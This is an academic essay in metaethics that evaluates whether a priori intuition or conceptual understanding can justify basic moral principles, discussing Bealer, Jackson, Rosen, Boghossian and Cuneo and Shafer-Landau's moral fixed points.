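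"Equilateral" concerns only sides and "equiangular" only angles, and a four-sided figure can be one without being the other. A rhombus, for example, has equal sides but can have unequal angles. To prove that a triangle with either property has the other, we need an axiom that connects lengths with angles. One such axiom is that two triangles match completely if two sides and the angle between them match. Without it, the result can fail. If we measure distance as a taxi would drive it on a grid of streets, the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) has three sides of length 2, but its angles are still 45, 45 and 90 degrees.

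The completeness clause implies that anyone who determinately understood the claim about triangles could settle it a priori. Bealer thinks such a person could also establish axioms strong enough to prove it, because the theory that settled the claim would presumably include them. He expects synthetic axioms of this sort to supply whatever a priori knowledge analytic truths leave out, and says it is hard to see what could prevent this.

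This is plausible for geometry. But unless some true property identity depends on an axiom, the argument gives us no reason to think the axiom is accessible to intuition. Bealer evidently means the theory to apply to ethics, since he lists goodness among the concepts someone could possess determinately, and *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* counts "ought" and "fair", like "good", as semantically stable. For the argument to cover moral principles, we still have to find a true property identity that depends on one.

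### Turning a moral principle into a property identity

The following derivation applies Bealer's method to the amusement principle, but it is not his own. Let *D* be the property of inflicting extreme pain on a person just for one's own amusement.

1. The amusement principle says that, necessarily, whatever is *D* is wrong.
2. This is logically equivalent to saying that, necessarily, something is *D* if and only if it is both *D* and wrong.
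3. Suppose that properties are identical whenever they necessarily belong to exactly the same things. Then (2) is equivalent to saying that being *D* is the same property as being *D* and wrong.

The result is a property identity. If it is true, completeness implies that anyone who determinately understood it could settle it a priori, and so could settle the amusement principle. If the principle is false, the denial of the identity is true, and they could settle the denial a priori. Every basic moral principle has the same form, so the guarantee would cover all of them.

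The argument depends mostly on the supposition in (3), and the triangle example seems to depend on it too. A philosopher who thought that equal sides and equal angles were two properties that always occur together in triangles would not accept that example as an identity.

The derivation may also prove too much, since it works for any necessary truth of the form "whatever is *F* is *G*". It would imply that a possible thinker could settle every general truth about the whole numbers, including those that any given set of axioms leaves unproved. Bealer faced a similar difficulty with the supposed identity between being a tomato and being a tomato such that God exists. *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* calls it "too much" to require that someone could settle every necessary truth a priori. To avoid this, he would give up the supposition in (3), deny that every such phrase picks out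 a property, or set contrived identities aside. "Being *D* and wrong" looks less contrived than the tomato case, because wrongness is at least a feature of the act. Still, both identities add a necessary truth to one side, so anyone who excluded the tomato case would have to explain why the case of the cruel act is allowed.

### Jackson's coextension argument

Even if that problem has a solution, the supposition in (3) is dangerous for non-naturalists. Suppose a bank manager wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems that no other act could have exactly the same circumstances, motives and consequences and yet be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* uses this case to introduce the idea that the moral *supervenes* on the non-moral, meaning that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference.

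Frank Jackson uses supervenience to argue that moral properties are descriptive, and Jackson and Pettit (1995) set out the reasoning in *Comments On Van Roojen*. For any moral sentence, such as "someone has acted wrongly", we can completely describe each possible world in which it is true without using moral words, then join the descriptions with "or". The resulting long sentence is true in every world where the moral sentence is true, because it includes a description of that world. Conversely, any world where the long sentence is true is descriptively identical to one where the moral sentence is true, so by supervenience the moral sentence is true there too. The two sentences are therefore necessarily equivalent.

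Jackson then extends the argument from sentences to predicates, in a passage that Brandom quotes in his course notes. Jackson says that for every moral predicate, some descriptive predicate necessarily applies to exactly the same things, and he concludes that moral properties are descriptive properties. If (3) is right, wrongness is therefore a descriptive property, which robust non-naturalists deny.

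"Descriptive" words here are all words except the moral and evaluative ones. Jackson and Pettit add that the words must *ascribe* the property, not merely refer to it. For example, "the property Moore most discusses in his first book" refers to goodness without ascribing it, so the phrase doesn't make goodness descriptive. In *Non-Naturalism*, Suikkanen objects to starting from vocabulary at all, because this seems to assume that properties divide the way our words for them do.

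The step from sentences to predicates also has a gap. Suppose a perfectly symmetrical world contains just two acts, alike in every descriptive respect, but only one is wrong. Suppose also that every world with this descriptive character contains exactly one wrong act. Then worlds that match descriptively also match morally, but no descriptive predicate applies only to the wrong act. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, argues that Jackson's conclusion about predicates does follow from stronger supervenience claims, but that these are more doubtful than the claim Jackson cites. This objection does little to help most non-naturalists, since they would also deny that two acts so alike could differ in wrongness.

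Jackson and Pettit say that necessary equivalence does not prove identity, though they think it makes a very strong case for it. They mention philosophers who hold that being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle are distinct properties, and reply that the arguments for this view are about something closer to concepts than to properties. Bealer needs Jackson and Pettit to be right about triangles, but if they are right about all properties, non-naturalism is hard to defend.

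### Distinguishing properties more finely

Most non-naturalists would therefore reject (3) and say that two properties can differ even if they necessarily belong to the same things. They can say that being *D* and wrong involves wrongness while being *D* does not, so these are different properties.

But then they are different properties whether or not the amusement principle is true. Completeness would still allow a possible thinker to settle that they are different, but the thinker would not learn from this whether cruelty is wrong. Similarly, the thinker could settle that goodness and pleasantness are different properties, as Moore held, without learning whether pleasure is good.

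A finer way of distinguishing properties may also separate equal sides from equal angles, and Bealer's argument about geometry would then lose its starting premise. A non-naturalist could reasonably hold that "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" describe a single shape, while wrongness is something over and above an act's descriptive features. This position secures the guarantee for geometry but gives up the identity between wrongness and a descriptive property.

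### Bealer's own theory of properties

Bealer's 1982 book *Quality and Concept* allows both ways of counting properties. Bealer (1994), in *Property Theory*, illustrates this with an example of two thoughts about one situation: a glass's being half full is the same as its being half empty, although there are two ways of looking at it.

The theory counts the most natural properties, which Bealer calls qualities, as identical if they necessarily belong to the same things. It distinguishes complex properties and propositions more finely. These are built from simple ones with operations such as "and" and "not", and are identical only if they have the same parts in the same arrangement. To be even is to be divisible by 2, and to be self-divisible is to be divisible by oneself. The number 2 is both, apparently for the same reason, that 2 is divisible by 2. But Bealer points out that a person can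 consciously think that 2 is even without thinking that it is self-divisible, so these are different propositions.

Non-naturalists can use this theory to answer Jackson. If wrongness is simple, it isn't identical to a property built from an enormous number of descriptions. But the theory also distinguishes being *D* and wrong from being *D*, because only the first has wrongness as a part. It would also distinguish the two triangle properties if it treated them as complex, so the 1999 examples presumably concern qualities. The guarantee would cover the amusement principle in the same way only if we counted being *D* and wrong as a quality. Wrongness might be one of the world's most natural properties, but inflicting pain for amusement is unlikely to be one.

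The theory even implies Jackson's conclusion in one case. If goodness and pleasantness are both simple and necessarily belong to the same things, then they are identical by Bealer's criterion, and Moore was wrong to distinguish them. A non-naturalist who thinks that only pleasure is good could not accept this.

### Refusing the infinite disjunction

Another option is to keep (3) but deny that Jackson's descriptive predicate stands for a property. The predicate is an infinite disjunction, an endless list of ways an act might be, joined by "or", and the acts that satisfy it may have nothing descriptive in common. If it doesn't stand for a property, there is no descriptive property for wrongness to be identical with. Being *D* and being both *D* and wrong could still be the same property, since both have short descriptions. This option gives the guarantee its best chance of covering moral principles.

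This way out works only if morality is complicated enough. Suppose an act is wrong exactly when some alternative would have produced more happiness. Then a short descriptive predicate necessarily applies to all and only wrong acts, so by (3), wrongness is a descriptive property, and no endless list is needed to show it. Non-naturalists who took this way out would have to reject utilitarianism because of their theory of properties, whatever they thought of it as a moral theory.

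The identity is also awkward for non-naturalists. It implies that when a cruel act is both *D* and wrong, no property beyond being *D* makes this so, whereas they think two properties do, cruelty and wrongness. It is hard to see why adding wrongness to *D* would yield nothing new, though this is not a contradiction, since a cruel act could still have wrongness as a separate property.

### Moral principles that are only normatively necessary

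Some philosophers question the word "necessarily" in (1). Many moral claims are unsurprisingly contingent. Väyrynen's *Against Moral Contingentism* repeats Gideon Rosen's example that kicking dogs for fun might not have been wrong if dogs had had shells like armadillos and had not minded. The dispute concerns "pure" moral laws, which don't depend on such facts. Kit Fine suggested in 2002 that these are necessary only in a weaker, normative sense.

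Rosen has developed the suggestion. On his definition, as Väyrynen reports it, a claim is normatively necessary if it is true and would still have been true whatever the non-normative facts had been. It could still be false in some possible worlds. *The Modal Status of Moral Principles* compares moral laws of this kind to laws of nature, which hold throughout our world although other laws were possible. Rosen's argument in *What Is Normative Necessity* combines non-naturalism with Fine's view that necessary truths come from the natures of things. If neither the nature of cruelty nor the nature of wrongness makes cruel acts wrong, then nothing makes the connection necessary in the stronger, metaphysical sense. In *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, Rosen (2017) claims only that some pure normative principles are metaphysically contingent.

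If wrongness can vary while everything descriptive stays the same, Jackson's argument fails. But the derivation also fails for any principle that is contingent in this way, because some possible acts would be *D* and not wrong. Being *D* would then be a different property from being both *D* and wrong, even according to (3).

Bealer distinguishes rational intuitions from a physicist's intuition that an undermined house will fall, because it does not seem that the house *must* fall. If moral laws are like laws of nature, someone to whom the amusement principle seems necessary might be right that cruelty is wrong but mistaken that it could not have been otherwise. Alternatively, the intuition might concern only normative necessity. It would then be accurate, but it would resemble the physicist's intuition in this respect, and Bealer's theory does not cover the physicist's intuition. *Intuition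 and the Autonomy of Philosophy* does not settle exactly what it is for an intuition to present something as necessary, so Bealer could try to extend the theory.

People's intuitions about necessity may not all agree. In *Moral supervenience*, Hattiangadi (2018) assumes non-naturalism and argues from conceivability that the moral does not supervene on the natural. Even a utilitarian can fairly easily conceive that utilitarianism is false, but it is much harder to conceive of a world just like ours in which torturing people for fun is fine. This kind of argument is therefore weakest for the principles we are surest of.

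Contingent moral laws cause a further problem for Bealer's correctness clause. Väyrynen imagines two worlds that are alike in every non-normative respect. In the first, throwing a person in front of a runaway trolley to save five others is wrong, and in the second it is right. He remarks that the usual arguments in moral theory don't depend on which of these worlds we are in. Duplicates in the two worlds would therefore reflect in the same way and presumably have the same intuitions. If the one in the first world could stably settle that throwing the person is wrong, the one in the second could too, and would be mistaken.

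The correctness clause rules out such a mistake in every possible world. So if the two understand the principle equally well, either neither understands it determinately or neither could stably settle it a priori. Fully understanding a contingent moral law would therefore rule out a stable a priori answer. One could avoid this by holding that the moral facts affect how well each of them understands "wrong", but then neither could discover by reflection whether they understood it.

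Väyrynen reports Rosen's reply to a related worry about reliability. Rosen holds that worlds with different moral laws are more remote from ours than any world that differs only in non-normative ways, so their existence does not prevent our moral beliefs from reliably tracking the actual laws. This may satisfy someone who thinks reliability concerns only nearby possibilities, but it does not meet Bealer's requirement, because he rejected ties to the truth that hold only because of how our world happens to be.

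Robust realists have another reason to hesitate. They usually hold that persons have a special value. *Robust ethical realism, necessary truths and the miracle of morality* points out that if this is contingent, as the existence of persons is, then it is a striking coincidence that persons both exist and have this value.

### What the correctness clause covers

The correctness clause applies to every proposition, so it covers moral principles whichever view of properties is true. If the amusement principle is true, nobody who determinately understands it could settle with a priori stability that it is false. This rules out a defender of cruelty who fully understands the question and would keep giving the same answer however much their thinking improved.

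However, the clause does not imply that anyone could stably settle a moral claim. A thinker might accept the amusement principle, reject it on becoming more intelligent, accept it again after a further improvement, and so on without end. This thinker never reaches a stable verdict, so there is none for the clause to rule out. If all moral reflection were like this, moral concepts would satisfy the clause trivially.

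Bealer holds that thinkers who never have an intuition either way do not really possess the concepts, but this claim relies on completeness. If no property identity depends on the amusement principle, completeness does not require anyone to be able to settle it, so wavering over it indefinitely need not show a failure of understanding.

Stable disagreement raises a different difficulty. Suppose two thinkers reach opposite verdicts about the trolley case, and no improvement would change either thinker's mind. If both determinately understood the question, the correctness clause would make both verdicts true, which is impossible. At least one of them must therefore fail to understand it determinately, perhaps because they have different concepts of wrongness. But to identify which one, we would need to know which verdict is true or have some independent test of understanding. Treating the disagreement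 about killing as a disagreement about who possesses the concept therefore gives us no new evidence for settling it.

The protection against stable error is also far removed from ordinary moral thinking. *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* allows that a civilisation might build theories on its intuitions throughout its history and still be persistently wrong. Bealer adds that no experiment the civilisation could perform would reveal the error.

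### How most intuitions can be true while every moral one is false

Modal reliabilism, which concerns how often a source leads to the truth, does not guarantee that moral intuitions are reliable. Even if intuition as a whole has a necessary tie to the truth, it could have a high rate of success overall and still fail completely on one subject, such as morality.

Suppose that a person in ideal conditions has 1,000 intuitions, 50 of them about morality, and that 95 per cent of the 1,000 are true. The 50 false ones could be exactly the moral ones. Bealer instead counts how many intuitions the person's best theory assesses correctly, but the same problem arises, because a theory that is right about 95 per cent of them could be wrong about every moral one.

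More generally, let *t* be the proportion of all intuitions that are true and *s* the proportion that are moral. In the worst case, all the false intuitions are moral, so the proportion of moral intuitions that must be true is 1 − (1 − *t*)/*s*, or zero if that figure is negative. If 95 per cent of 1,000 intuitions are true, at least 50 moral intuitions must be true when 100 of the 1,000 are moral, and at least 450 when 500 are. High overall reliability therefore guarantees reliability about a subject only if intuitions about that subject make up a large enough share of the total.

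Errors may not be spread evenly across our intuitions. Upbringing or natural selection could have distorted many of our moral intuitions together without affecting our intuitions about arithmetic. Field's challenge concerns this possibility, so we can't assume that moral intuitions are representative of intuitions in general.

Bealer's definition tests the reliability of a basic source of evidence as a whole, although it could test reliability about each subject separately. It requires such a source to be a natural kind of mental attitude, such as intuition, belief or guessing. Moral intuition is intuition about a particular subject rather than a separate attitude, so the definition does not test it on its own.

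His account of concepts suggests something stronger. According to *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, determinately possessing a concept includes having intuitions about how *that concept* behaves that are strongly tied to the truth in good conditions. Applied to *wrong*, this seems to imply that intuitions about wrongness are mostly true. But many of these intuitions do not concern which acts are wrong, such as the intuitions that nobody ought to do what is wrong, that an act cannot be both wrong and permissible, and that two acts alike in every other respect are alike in wrongness. If 45 of the 50 moral intuitions were of this sort and only 5 concerned basic moral principles, 90 per cent could be true even if all 5 were false.

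## The argument that understanding "wrong" does not settle what is wrong

The claim that nobody ought to do what is wrong is about what follows from calling an act wrong, while the amusement principle is about which acts to call wrong. Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, argues that understanding can justify a claim like "whatever is wrong merits moral disapproval", but can never justify, by itself, a claim about which acts are wrong. He develops the argument in *Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori*, where "synthetic" means "not epistemically analytic". He starts from an argument of Moore's, which he thinks reaches the right conclusion for inadequate reasons.

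### Moore's open question argument

Moore argued that any definition of "good" would fail, and the same argument can be made about "wrong". Suppose "wrong" meant "causing more suffering than some alternative". Then the answer to "this act causes more suffering than some alternative, but is it wrong?" would be yes by definition, and nobody who understood the question could doubt it. But people who understand the words do doubt whether all such acts are wrong, so the definition must be mistaken.

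Boghossian takes the argument to rest on the premise that a person could fully understand any substantive moral proposition and still reject it. He calls a moral proposition substantive if it attributes a moral property, such as wrongness or rightness, to a particular kind of act. "If an act is wrong, it merits moral disapproval" is trivial by comparison. He objects that Moore gives no reason to believe the premise, and that Moore's conclusion would not follow from it anyway.

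Williamson thinks that people can competently reject any proposition, which would give Moore the reason he needs. Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, denies this. Suppose a logician rejects the inference from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple" because she thinks that inferences of this form break down in quantum mechanics. She may still find the inference compelling considered on its own, and on Boghossian's view this is what understanding "and" requires. If she stopped seeing any appeal in it, and attributed other people's acceptance of it to indoctrination, he would doubt that she still meant *and* by the word. But if understanding "and" involves finding some inferences compelling, understanding "wrong" might involve finding some moral principles compelling, and Moore has to show that it doesn't.

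The claim about dissent also does not affect the Basis version, because that version allows people to reject a principle that their understanding would justify them in accepting.

### Moral judgement and disapproval

In *Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori*, Boghossian says that a suitably modified version of Moore's argument defeats definitions of moral terms and the Constitutive version of justification by understanding. He may have a different modification in mind, but one that would work starts from the premise that judging an act wrong is, in part, disapproving of it. Let *D* be any descriptive feature. A person can judge that an act is *D* without disapproving of it. If the premise is true, judging that an act is *D* is therefore not the same as judging that it is wrong, so "wrong" does not mean "*D*".

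The same reasoning counts against the Constitutive version. If understanding the principle "whatever is *D* is wrong" partly consisted in being disposed to accept it, everyone who understood it would be disposed to disapprove of whatever they took to be *D*. But it seems that someone could understand the principle without having this disposition.

An amoralist, someone who sincerely judges that cruelty is wrong but does not mind it at all, would be a counterexample to the connection between judgement and attitude. If amoralists are possible, a person who does not disapprove of an act may still judge it wrong. Some philosophers answer that amoralists only use "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong". A weaker connection would leave room for amoralists. Boghossian says that to call an act wrong is *always* to claim that it merits moral disapproval, but only *typically* to express disapproval.

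The weaker connection still supports a modified argument. If accepting a principle were part of understanding "wrong", people who understood the word would typically disapprove of the acts in question. Many people who understand "wrong" feel no disapproval of eating meat, so accepting that eating meat is wrong can't be part of understanding the word. The argument is harder to apply to the amusement principle, because hardly anyone is indifferent to torture for fun, and a defender of the Constitutive version can say that the few who are do not fully grasp what "wrong" means. The modified argument is therefore least convincing for the principles that seem most likely to be part of understanding "wrong".

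Even where it succeeds, the modified argument does not exclude the Basis version. Suppose an epistemologist adopts a theory on which knowing something is just being able to give the right answer. On this theory, an examinee who gives all the right dates but is convinced that he is guessing knows the dates without believing them, so the epistemologist denies that people believe whatever they know. Her understanding of "know" and "believe" may still justify the claim she denies, even though her theory keeps her from appreciating this. Boghossian compares her to someone who sees a fox in New York but believes that the city has no foxes, only dogs that look like them. This person has good visual evidence of a fox but disregards it. Similarly, if people's upbringing has left them indifferent to some form of cruelty, their understanding of "wrong" might still give them a good reason to condemn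 it.

### Asking whether a concept of wrong is the correct one

To exclude the Basis version, Boghossian has to show that understanding "wrong" gives nobody such a reason. His argument has four premises:

1. At a minimum, to call an act wrong is to claim that it merits a distinctively moral kind of disapproval.
2. If understanding were enough to justify believing that whatever is *D* is wrong, the concept *wrong* would have to include more than this minimum. It would have to include or imply a view about which acts are wrong.
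3. Someone who fully understands a concept that includes such a view can still ask whether it is the correct concept of wrong, the one that applies to the acts that really merit moral disapproval.
4. If that question is open, understanding the concept does not by itself justify believing that those acts are wrong.

It follows that no substantive moral principle is epistemically analytic, on either the Constitutive or the Basis version. His example is a concept of wrong that implies ignoring another person's pain is wrong if one could relieve it at little cost. We might all agree that ignoring the pain is wrong according to this concept and still ask whether it is genuinely wrong.

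We can't do this with "quadrilateral". If someone says that, according to her concept, a quadrilateral always has four sides, we can ask whether other people use the word as she does. But it makes no sense to ask whether her concept is correct about how many sides quadrilaterals *really* have. Someone whose concept required five sides would be thinking of a different shape, not making a mistake about quadrilaterals.

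Natural-kind concepts look more like moral ones, because people do criticise them. Someone's concept of fish might cover every animal that lives in the sea, including whales. A biologist would object that these animals have little else in common, but would not deny that whales live in the sea. Boghossian says that in such cases we are asking whether the concept carves nature at its joints, that is, whether the claims built into it are lawlike, whereas in the moral case we are asking whether the claims built into the concept are true.

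Thick evaluative concepts have verdicts built in. Anyone who understands "blasphemous" knows that insulting a god is blasphemous and that people normally use the word to condemn. An atheist can understand the word as well as any believer and still think that nothing merits disapproval for being blasphemous. To say so, the atheist needs a word like the thin term "wrong", which lets speakers condemn acts, or decline to condemn them, without already specifying which acts to condemn.

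If the argument works, thin moral concepts consist only of a normative role. To think of an act as wrong is to think of it as meriting a certain kind of disapproval, and the concept does not determine which acts merit it. Moral disagreement fits this conclusion. When the logician no longer finds it appealing to infer "Mary ate the apple", we begin to suspect that she has changed the meaning of "and". But when two people disagree about whether it is wrong to ignore a stranger's pain, and both use "wrong" to condemn, we still treat them as disagreeing about the same thing, however long they argue.

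Boghossian thinks the argument applies to every normative concept, including those of rationality and justified belief. Because he counts knowledge as normative, he allows that understanding may not justify even the claim that people believe whatever they know. This is a considerable drawback, since that claim is a standard example of something we can know by understanding it. A reader who is confident of the example might conclude that the argument proves too much.

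### Whether the question changes the subject

When we ask whether ignoring the pain is *genuinely wrong*, "wrong" must express some concept. We can call the concept with the verdict about pain built into it "wrong-plus". If we ask the question using wrong-plus, the answer is trivially yes. If we use another concept, the question may be open, but a defender of the Basis version can say that we have changed the subject. An open question would show that the two concepts differ, but understanding wrong-plus might still justify the verdicts built into it.

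One form of this objection distinguishes finding out what is in our concepts from deciding whether to keep them. In *After Metaethics*, McPherson and Plunkett (2025) describe the conceptual ethics of normativity, a field that assesses our normative words and concepts and possible alternatives to them. *Metaethics and the Conceptual Ethics of Normativity* distinguishes this project from understanding what our actual normative thought is about. It grants that some theories of what determines a concept's content complicate the distinction, but argues that the distinction survives. If the correctness question is about whether we *should use* wrong-plus, we could answer no without denying anything that follows from wrong-plus, because a concept can be useless or harmful even if every claim built into it is true.

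Treating the question as one about which concepts to use would not make it easier to answer. *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics* (2022) argues against the hope that knowing which concepts to use is less mysterious than knowing the answers to traditional philosophical questions.

Boghossian's wording suggests a better reading of the question, which is whether wrong-plus acts merit moral disapproval. Someone who has the concept wrong-plus follows two rules. One lets them infer that an act is wrong-plus from the fact that it ignores pain the agent could easily relieve. The other lets them infer that a wrong-plus act merits moral disapproval. Like the rules for "tonk", the two together allow an inference that neither allows alone, here from a plain description of an act to the claim that it merits disapproval. Whether this inference ever leads from truth to falsehood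 depends on which acts merit disapproval.

On this reading, which goes a little beyond what Boghossian says, the correctness question does not change the subject, because meriting disapproval is already part of wrong-plus. It also explains why understanding wrong-plus is not enough to justify its verdicts, just as a person can know exactly how the rules for "tonk" work without being justified in following them.

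But a defender of the Basis version can now say instead that understanding "merits moral disapproval" justifies believing that torture for amusement merits moral disapproval. We could ask whether our concept of meriting disapproval is the correct one, but we would need some normative concept to ask it with. Eventually the only one left would be the concept in question, and we would be asking whether what merits disapproval merits disapproval. Asking whether this last concept is correct cannot show that it has no verdicts built into it, and it may have a few that we have no independent way to question.

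Boghossian's example helps his argument, because people can easily doubt whether it is always wrong to ignore pain that one could relieve. It is less clear that anyone could seriously wonder whether torture for amusement, which merits disapproval according to our concept of wrongness, *really* merits it.

Boghossian also cannot rely on the mere fact that people can ask whether a moral concept is correct, since he himself points out, against Moore, that a person can doubt a claim that their understanding justifies. He has to say that the question is legitimate because a moral concept, unlike the concept of a quadrilateral, can get the facts right or wrong. He admits that this may presuppose some realism about morality, though no more than he accepts. Robust non-naturalists cannot object to this presupposition, since they think that what merits disapproval does not depend on our concepts or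 attitudes. Someone who thought that our moral concepts themselves make acts wrong could reject it, and the argument with it.

### Whether a role could still determine the verdicts

Even if thin concepts consist only of a role, something may determine which acts they apply to. The phrase "the smallest prime number above 100" does not mention 101, but anyone who understands it can work out a priori that only 101 fits. The phrase "the tallest person in the room" also applies to a definite person, but understanding it does not tell us who, because that depends on who is in the room. "Merits moral disapproval" might resemble either phrase.

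If "wrong" resembles "the smallest prime above 100", a person could work out from the role of "wrong" that torture for amusement is wrong, and the amusement principle would be epistemically analytic. Boghossian means to rule this out, since his question about correctness applies to whatever follows from a concept in a suitably broad sense. People do seem able to wonder whether a derived moral principle is correct, whereas it makes no sense to wonder whether 101 is the *correct* smallest prime above 100.

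However, if nobody has worked out whether a moral principle follows from the role of "wrong", our sense that the question is open is not a very good guide. The question would seem open to anyone who did not know the derivation, even if one existed. Kantians have long tried to derive moral principles from the bare idea of a requirement that binds every rational agent, but they have not persuaded most other philosophers. Until someone succeeds, a non-naturalist cannot use the mere possibility of a derivation to explain how we know that cruelty is wrong.

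If "merits moral disapproval" is more like "the tallest person in the room", something outside the concept helps determine which acts are wrong. Boghossian's argument is compatible with this because it concerns moral concepts, not moral properties. Fine took Moore's argument to show that moral truths are not built into the natures of rightness and wrongness either, and concluded that they hold only with normative necessity. Boghossian replies that his version of the argument does not support this conclusion. A concept of wrong is correct if it reflects what wrongness is, and wrongness could have a nature that makes torture for amusement wrong in every possible world. He adds that if moral truths were contingent in the way Fine suggests, it would be very hard to see how we could know them a priori.

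*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) also defends a view that treats moral judgements as true or false but avoids analytic definitions. On such a view, there could be a definite answer to which acts are wrong, but someone who understood "wrong" perfectly might be unable to discover it by reflection.

### Consequences for the guarantee

Understanding might lead someone to a justified belief in two ways. Sometimes people work a claim out, as when they infer that a quadrilateral has four interior angles, or picture two circles of different sizes and see that the circles cross at no more than two points. Other claims simply strike them as true. In the trolley case, for example, killing one person to save five seems wrong to many people who cannot say why. The amusement principle is probably like this for most people, so if their understanding justifies their belief in it, it must do so by producing an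 intuition.

According to Boghossian, moral intuitions cannot justify beliefs through understanding alone, because an intuition that merely revealed the nature of a person's concept of wrong would leave open whether the concept was correct. He takes this to count against Ernest Sosa, Alvin Goldman and Joel Pust, who accept that intuitions justify beliefs but attribute this to understanding. It would also count against Audi's theory of self-evidence. Boghossian concludes that some intuitions justify beliefs in a way that does not depend on understanding alone. In *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, Williamson thinks this proposal risks justifying the beliefs of bigots too.

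Sosa could reply that understanding gives people a reliable competence for telling true moral claims from false ones, and that beliefs that come from such a competence are justified. Boghossian rejects this reply because he rejects reliabilism, the view that reliability is what makes beliefs justified. Someone who accepts reliabilism will want to know whether understanding could give people such a competence, and the same question arises for Bealer.

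Bealer holds that intuitions are evidence and that fully possessing a concept explains why they are reliable. He can therefore agree that understanding "wrong" does not itself justify any belief about which acts are wrong. His view is also compatible with the connection between moral judgement and disapproval. According to Bealer (1996), possessing a concept determinately includes being able to have intuitions about how it behaves, but having an intuition is not the same as making a judgement. Cruelty could seem wrong to people who have not yet judged that it is wrong, so their lack of disapproval would not be evidence about which intuitions they could have.

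The claim that thin concepts consist only of a role is a bigger problem for him. In the multigon example, the concept that the woman fully possesses either covers triangles or does not, so it is unsurprising that her intuition about triangles is right. But if fully possessing the concept *wrong* only means mastering its role, two people could possess it equally well, both knowing that wrong acts merit disapproval, while one had mostly true intuitions about which acts are wrong and the other had mostly false ones. Full possession would then not explain why anyone's intuitions were true. A concept like wrong-plus would not help. Possessing it might explain why people have reliable intuitions about which acts are wrong-plus, but not why those acts would merit disapproval.

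Bealer can resist this argument by denying that mastery of a concept's role is enough for full possession. Boghossian counts people as understanding a concept if they have mastered it, and if its role makes it the concept it is, mastering it means fully grasping that role. Bealer's determinate possession requires more, since it depends on what a thinker could settle about properties under ideal conditions. This can include identities that no definition contains, such as the one between being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle. If wrongness has a nature of its own, fully possessing the concept *wrong* might likewise involve being able to settle which acts are wrong, even though the concept contains no verdicts.

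Boghossian's argument does not rule this out, so it does not refute Bealer. But it removes the simplest reason to expect full possession to bring reliable moral intuitions, namely that the verdicts are part of the concept. Bealer would instead need a reason based on the nature of wrongness. For triangles, he can appeal to an identity between properties, but a non-naturalist cannot easily accept the corresponding identity between being cruel and being both cruel and wrong.

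## The reply that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths

A non-naturalist could reply that the concept does include the verdicts. In *The Moral Fixed Points*, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that some claims about which acts are wrong are true because of what the concept *wrong* is. They think this thin concept is much more like a thick one than most philosophers believe. If they are right, someone who grasps the concept well has a reason to expect some of their moral intuitions to be true, and Bealer's theory did not provide a reason of that kind.

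### The list and its restrictions

They call these claims moral fixed points and give ten examples:

- Killing a person for recreation is wrong.
- Breaking a promise that someone is relying on, just for convenience, is wrong.
- Humiliating people for pleasure is wrong.
- Torturing people because they have inconvenienced you is wrong.
- Burdening people severely just because of how they look is wrong.
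- Satisfying a mild desire is wrong if it takes the deaths of many innocent people.
- Thanking a benefactor who made a large and purely altruistic sacrifice is admirable.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is easy and costs very little.
- If acting justly costs nothing, then other things equal one should do it.
- Other people's interests sometimes matter more, morally, than our own.

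"Wrong" here means *pro tanto* wrong, so each feature counts against an act but something else might outweigh it. The amusement principle is not on the list word for word, but the paper treats the wrongness of torturing others for fun the same way it treats the claims on the list.

The claims apply only to beings like us in worlds like ours. Beings like us have bodies, die, feel pleasure and pain, can make friends and do not lose their memories every day. In a world like ours, nature follows stable laws and people do not pop in and out of existence. This restriction excludes cases like Rosen's dogs with armadillo shells, where a different biology would change what is wrong.

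Within these limits, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that any reasonably comprehensive and consistent moral system must include the fixed points. A code that left them out would be some other kind of normative system, as etiquette is. They admit that their list is incomplete and may contain mistakes. The fixed points need not be basic principles, since a single supreme principle might imply all of them. They leave open whether that principle would also be a conceptual truth.

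### Concepts that have essences

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau treat concepts as abstract ways of thinking about things. They trace this view from Aristotle to Frege, and it is older than the usual view that concepts are in the mind. On their view, many people can share a concept, and it would exist even if nobody ever used it. The concept *wrong* could only have been about wrongness, even though the word "wrong" could have meant *blue*. They conclude that each concept has an essence, which makes it the concept it is.

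They then define a claim of the form "*x* is *F*" as a conceptual truth if the essence of the concept *F* guarantees that anything falling under the concept *x* also falls under *F*. For example, "recreational killing is wrong" is a conceptual truth if the essence of *wrong* guarantees that every recreational killing falls under it.

They distinguish conceptual truths from analytic ones. By "analytic" they mean a sentence that is true solely because of what its words mean, a notion that Quine and Boghossian reject. Conceptual truths are propositions, and some may involve concepts for which no language has a word. Conceptual truths can also be informative. One of the paper's examples is that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, which was far from evident before 1963. The fixed points are synthetic in the definitional sense, since no definition of "wrong" mentions recreational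 killing.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also say that the fixed points do not identify one property with another. Bealer's completeness clause concerns property identities, so it would not apply to the fixed points. To combine the two theories, a non-naturalist would have to add a clause under which anyone who determinately understands a conceptual truth could settle it.

The paper gives no general test for conceptual truth, but it lists four marks. A conceptual truth is necessary if true. It has "framework status", meaning that it helps to fix what the subject is. For example, someone who denies that God is perfect arguably isn't using the usual concept of God. Its denial tends to bewilder people who are competent with the concepts. One can know it a priori just by understanding those concepts well enough.

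Boghossian would dispute the fourth mark, so it can't count as independent evidence against him. The first mark doesn't separate conceptual truths from other necessary truths, such as that water is H₂O. If the essence of *wrong* included everything necessarily true of wrong acts, every true moral principle would be a conceptual truth, however hard it was to discover. Calling a principle a conceptual truth would then not show whether we could know it by understanding its concepts. The case for treating the fixed points differently rests mostly on the other two marks, framework status and bewilderment.

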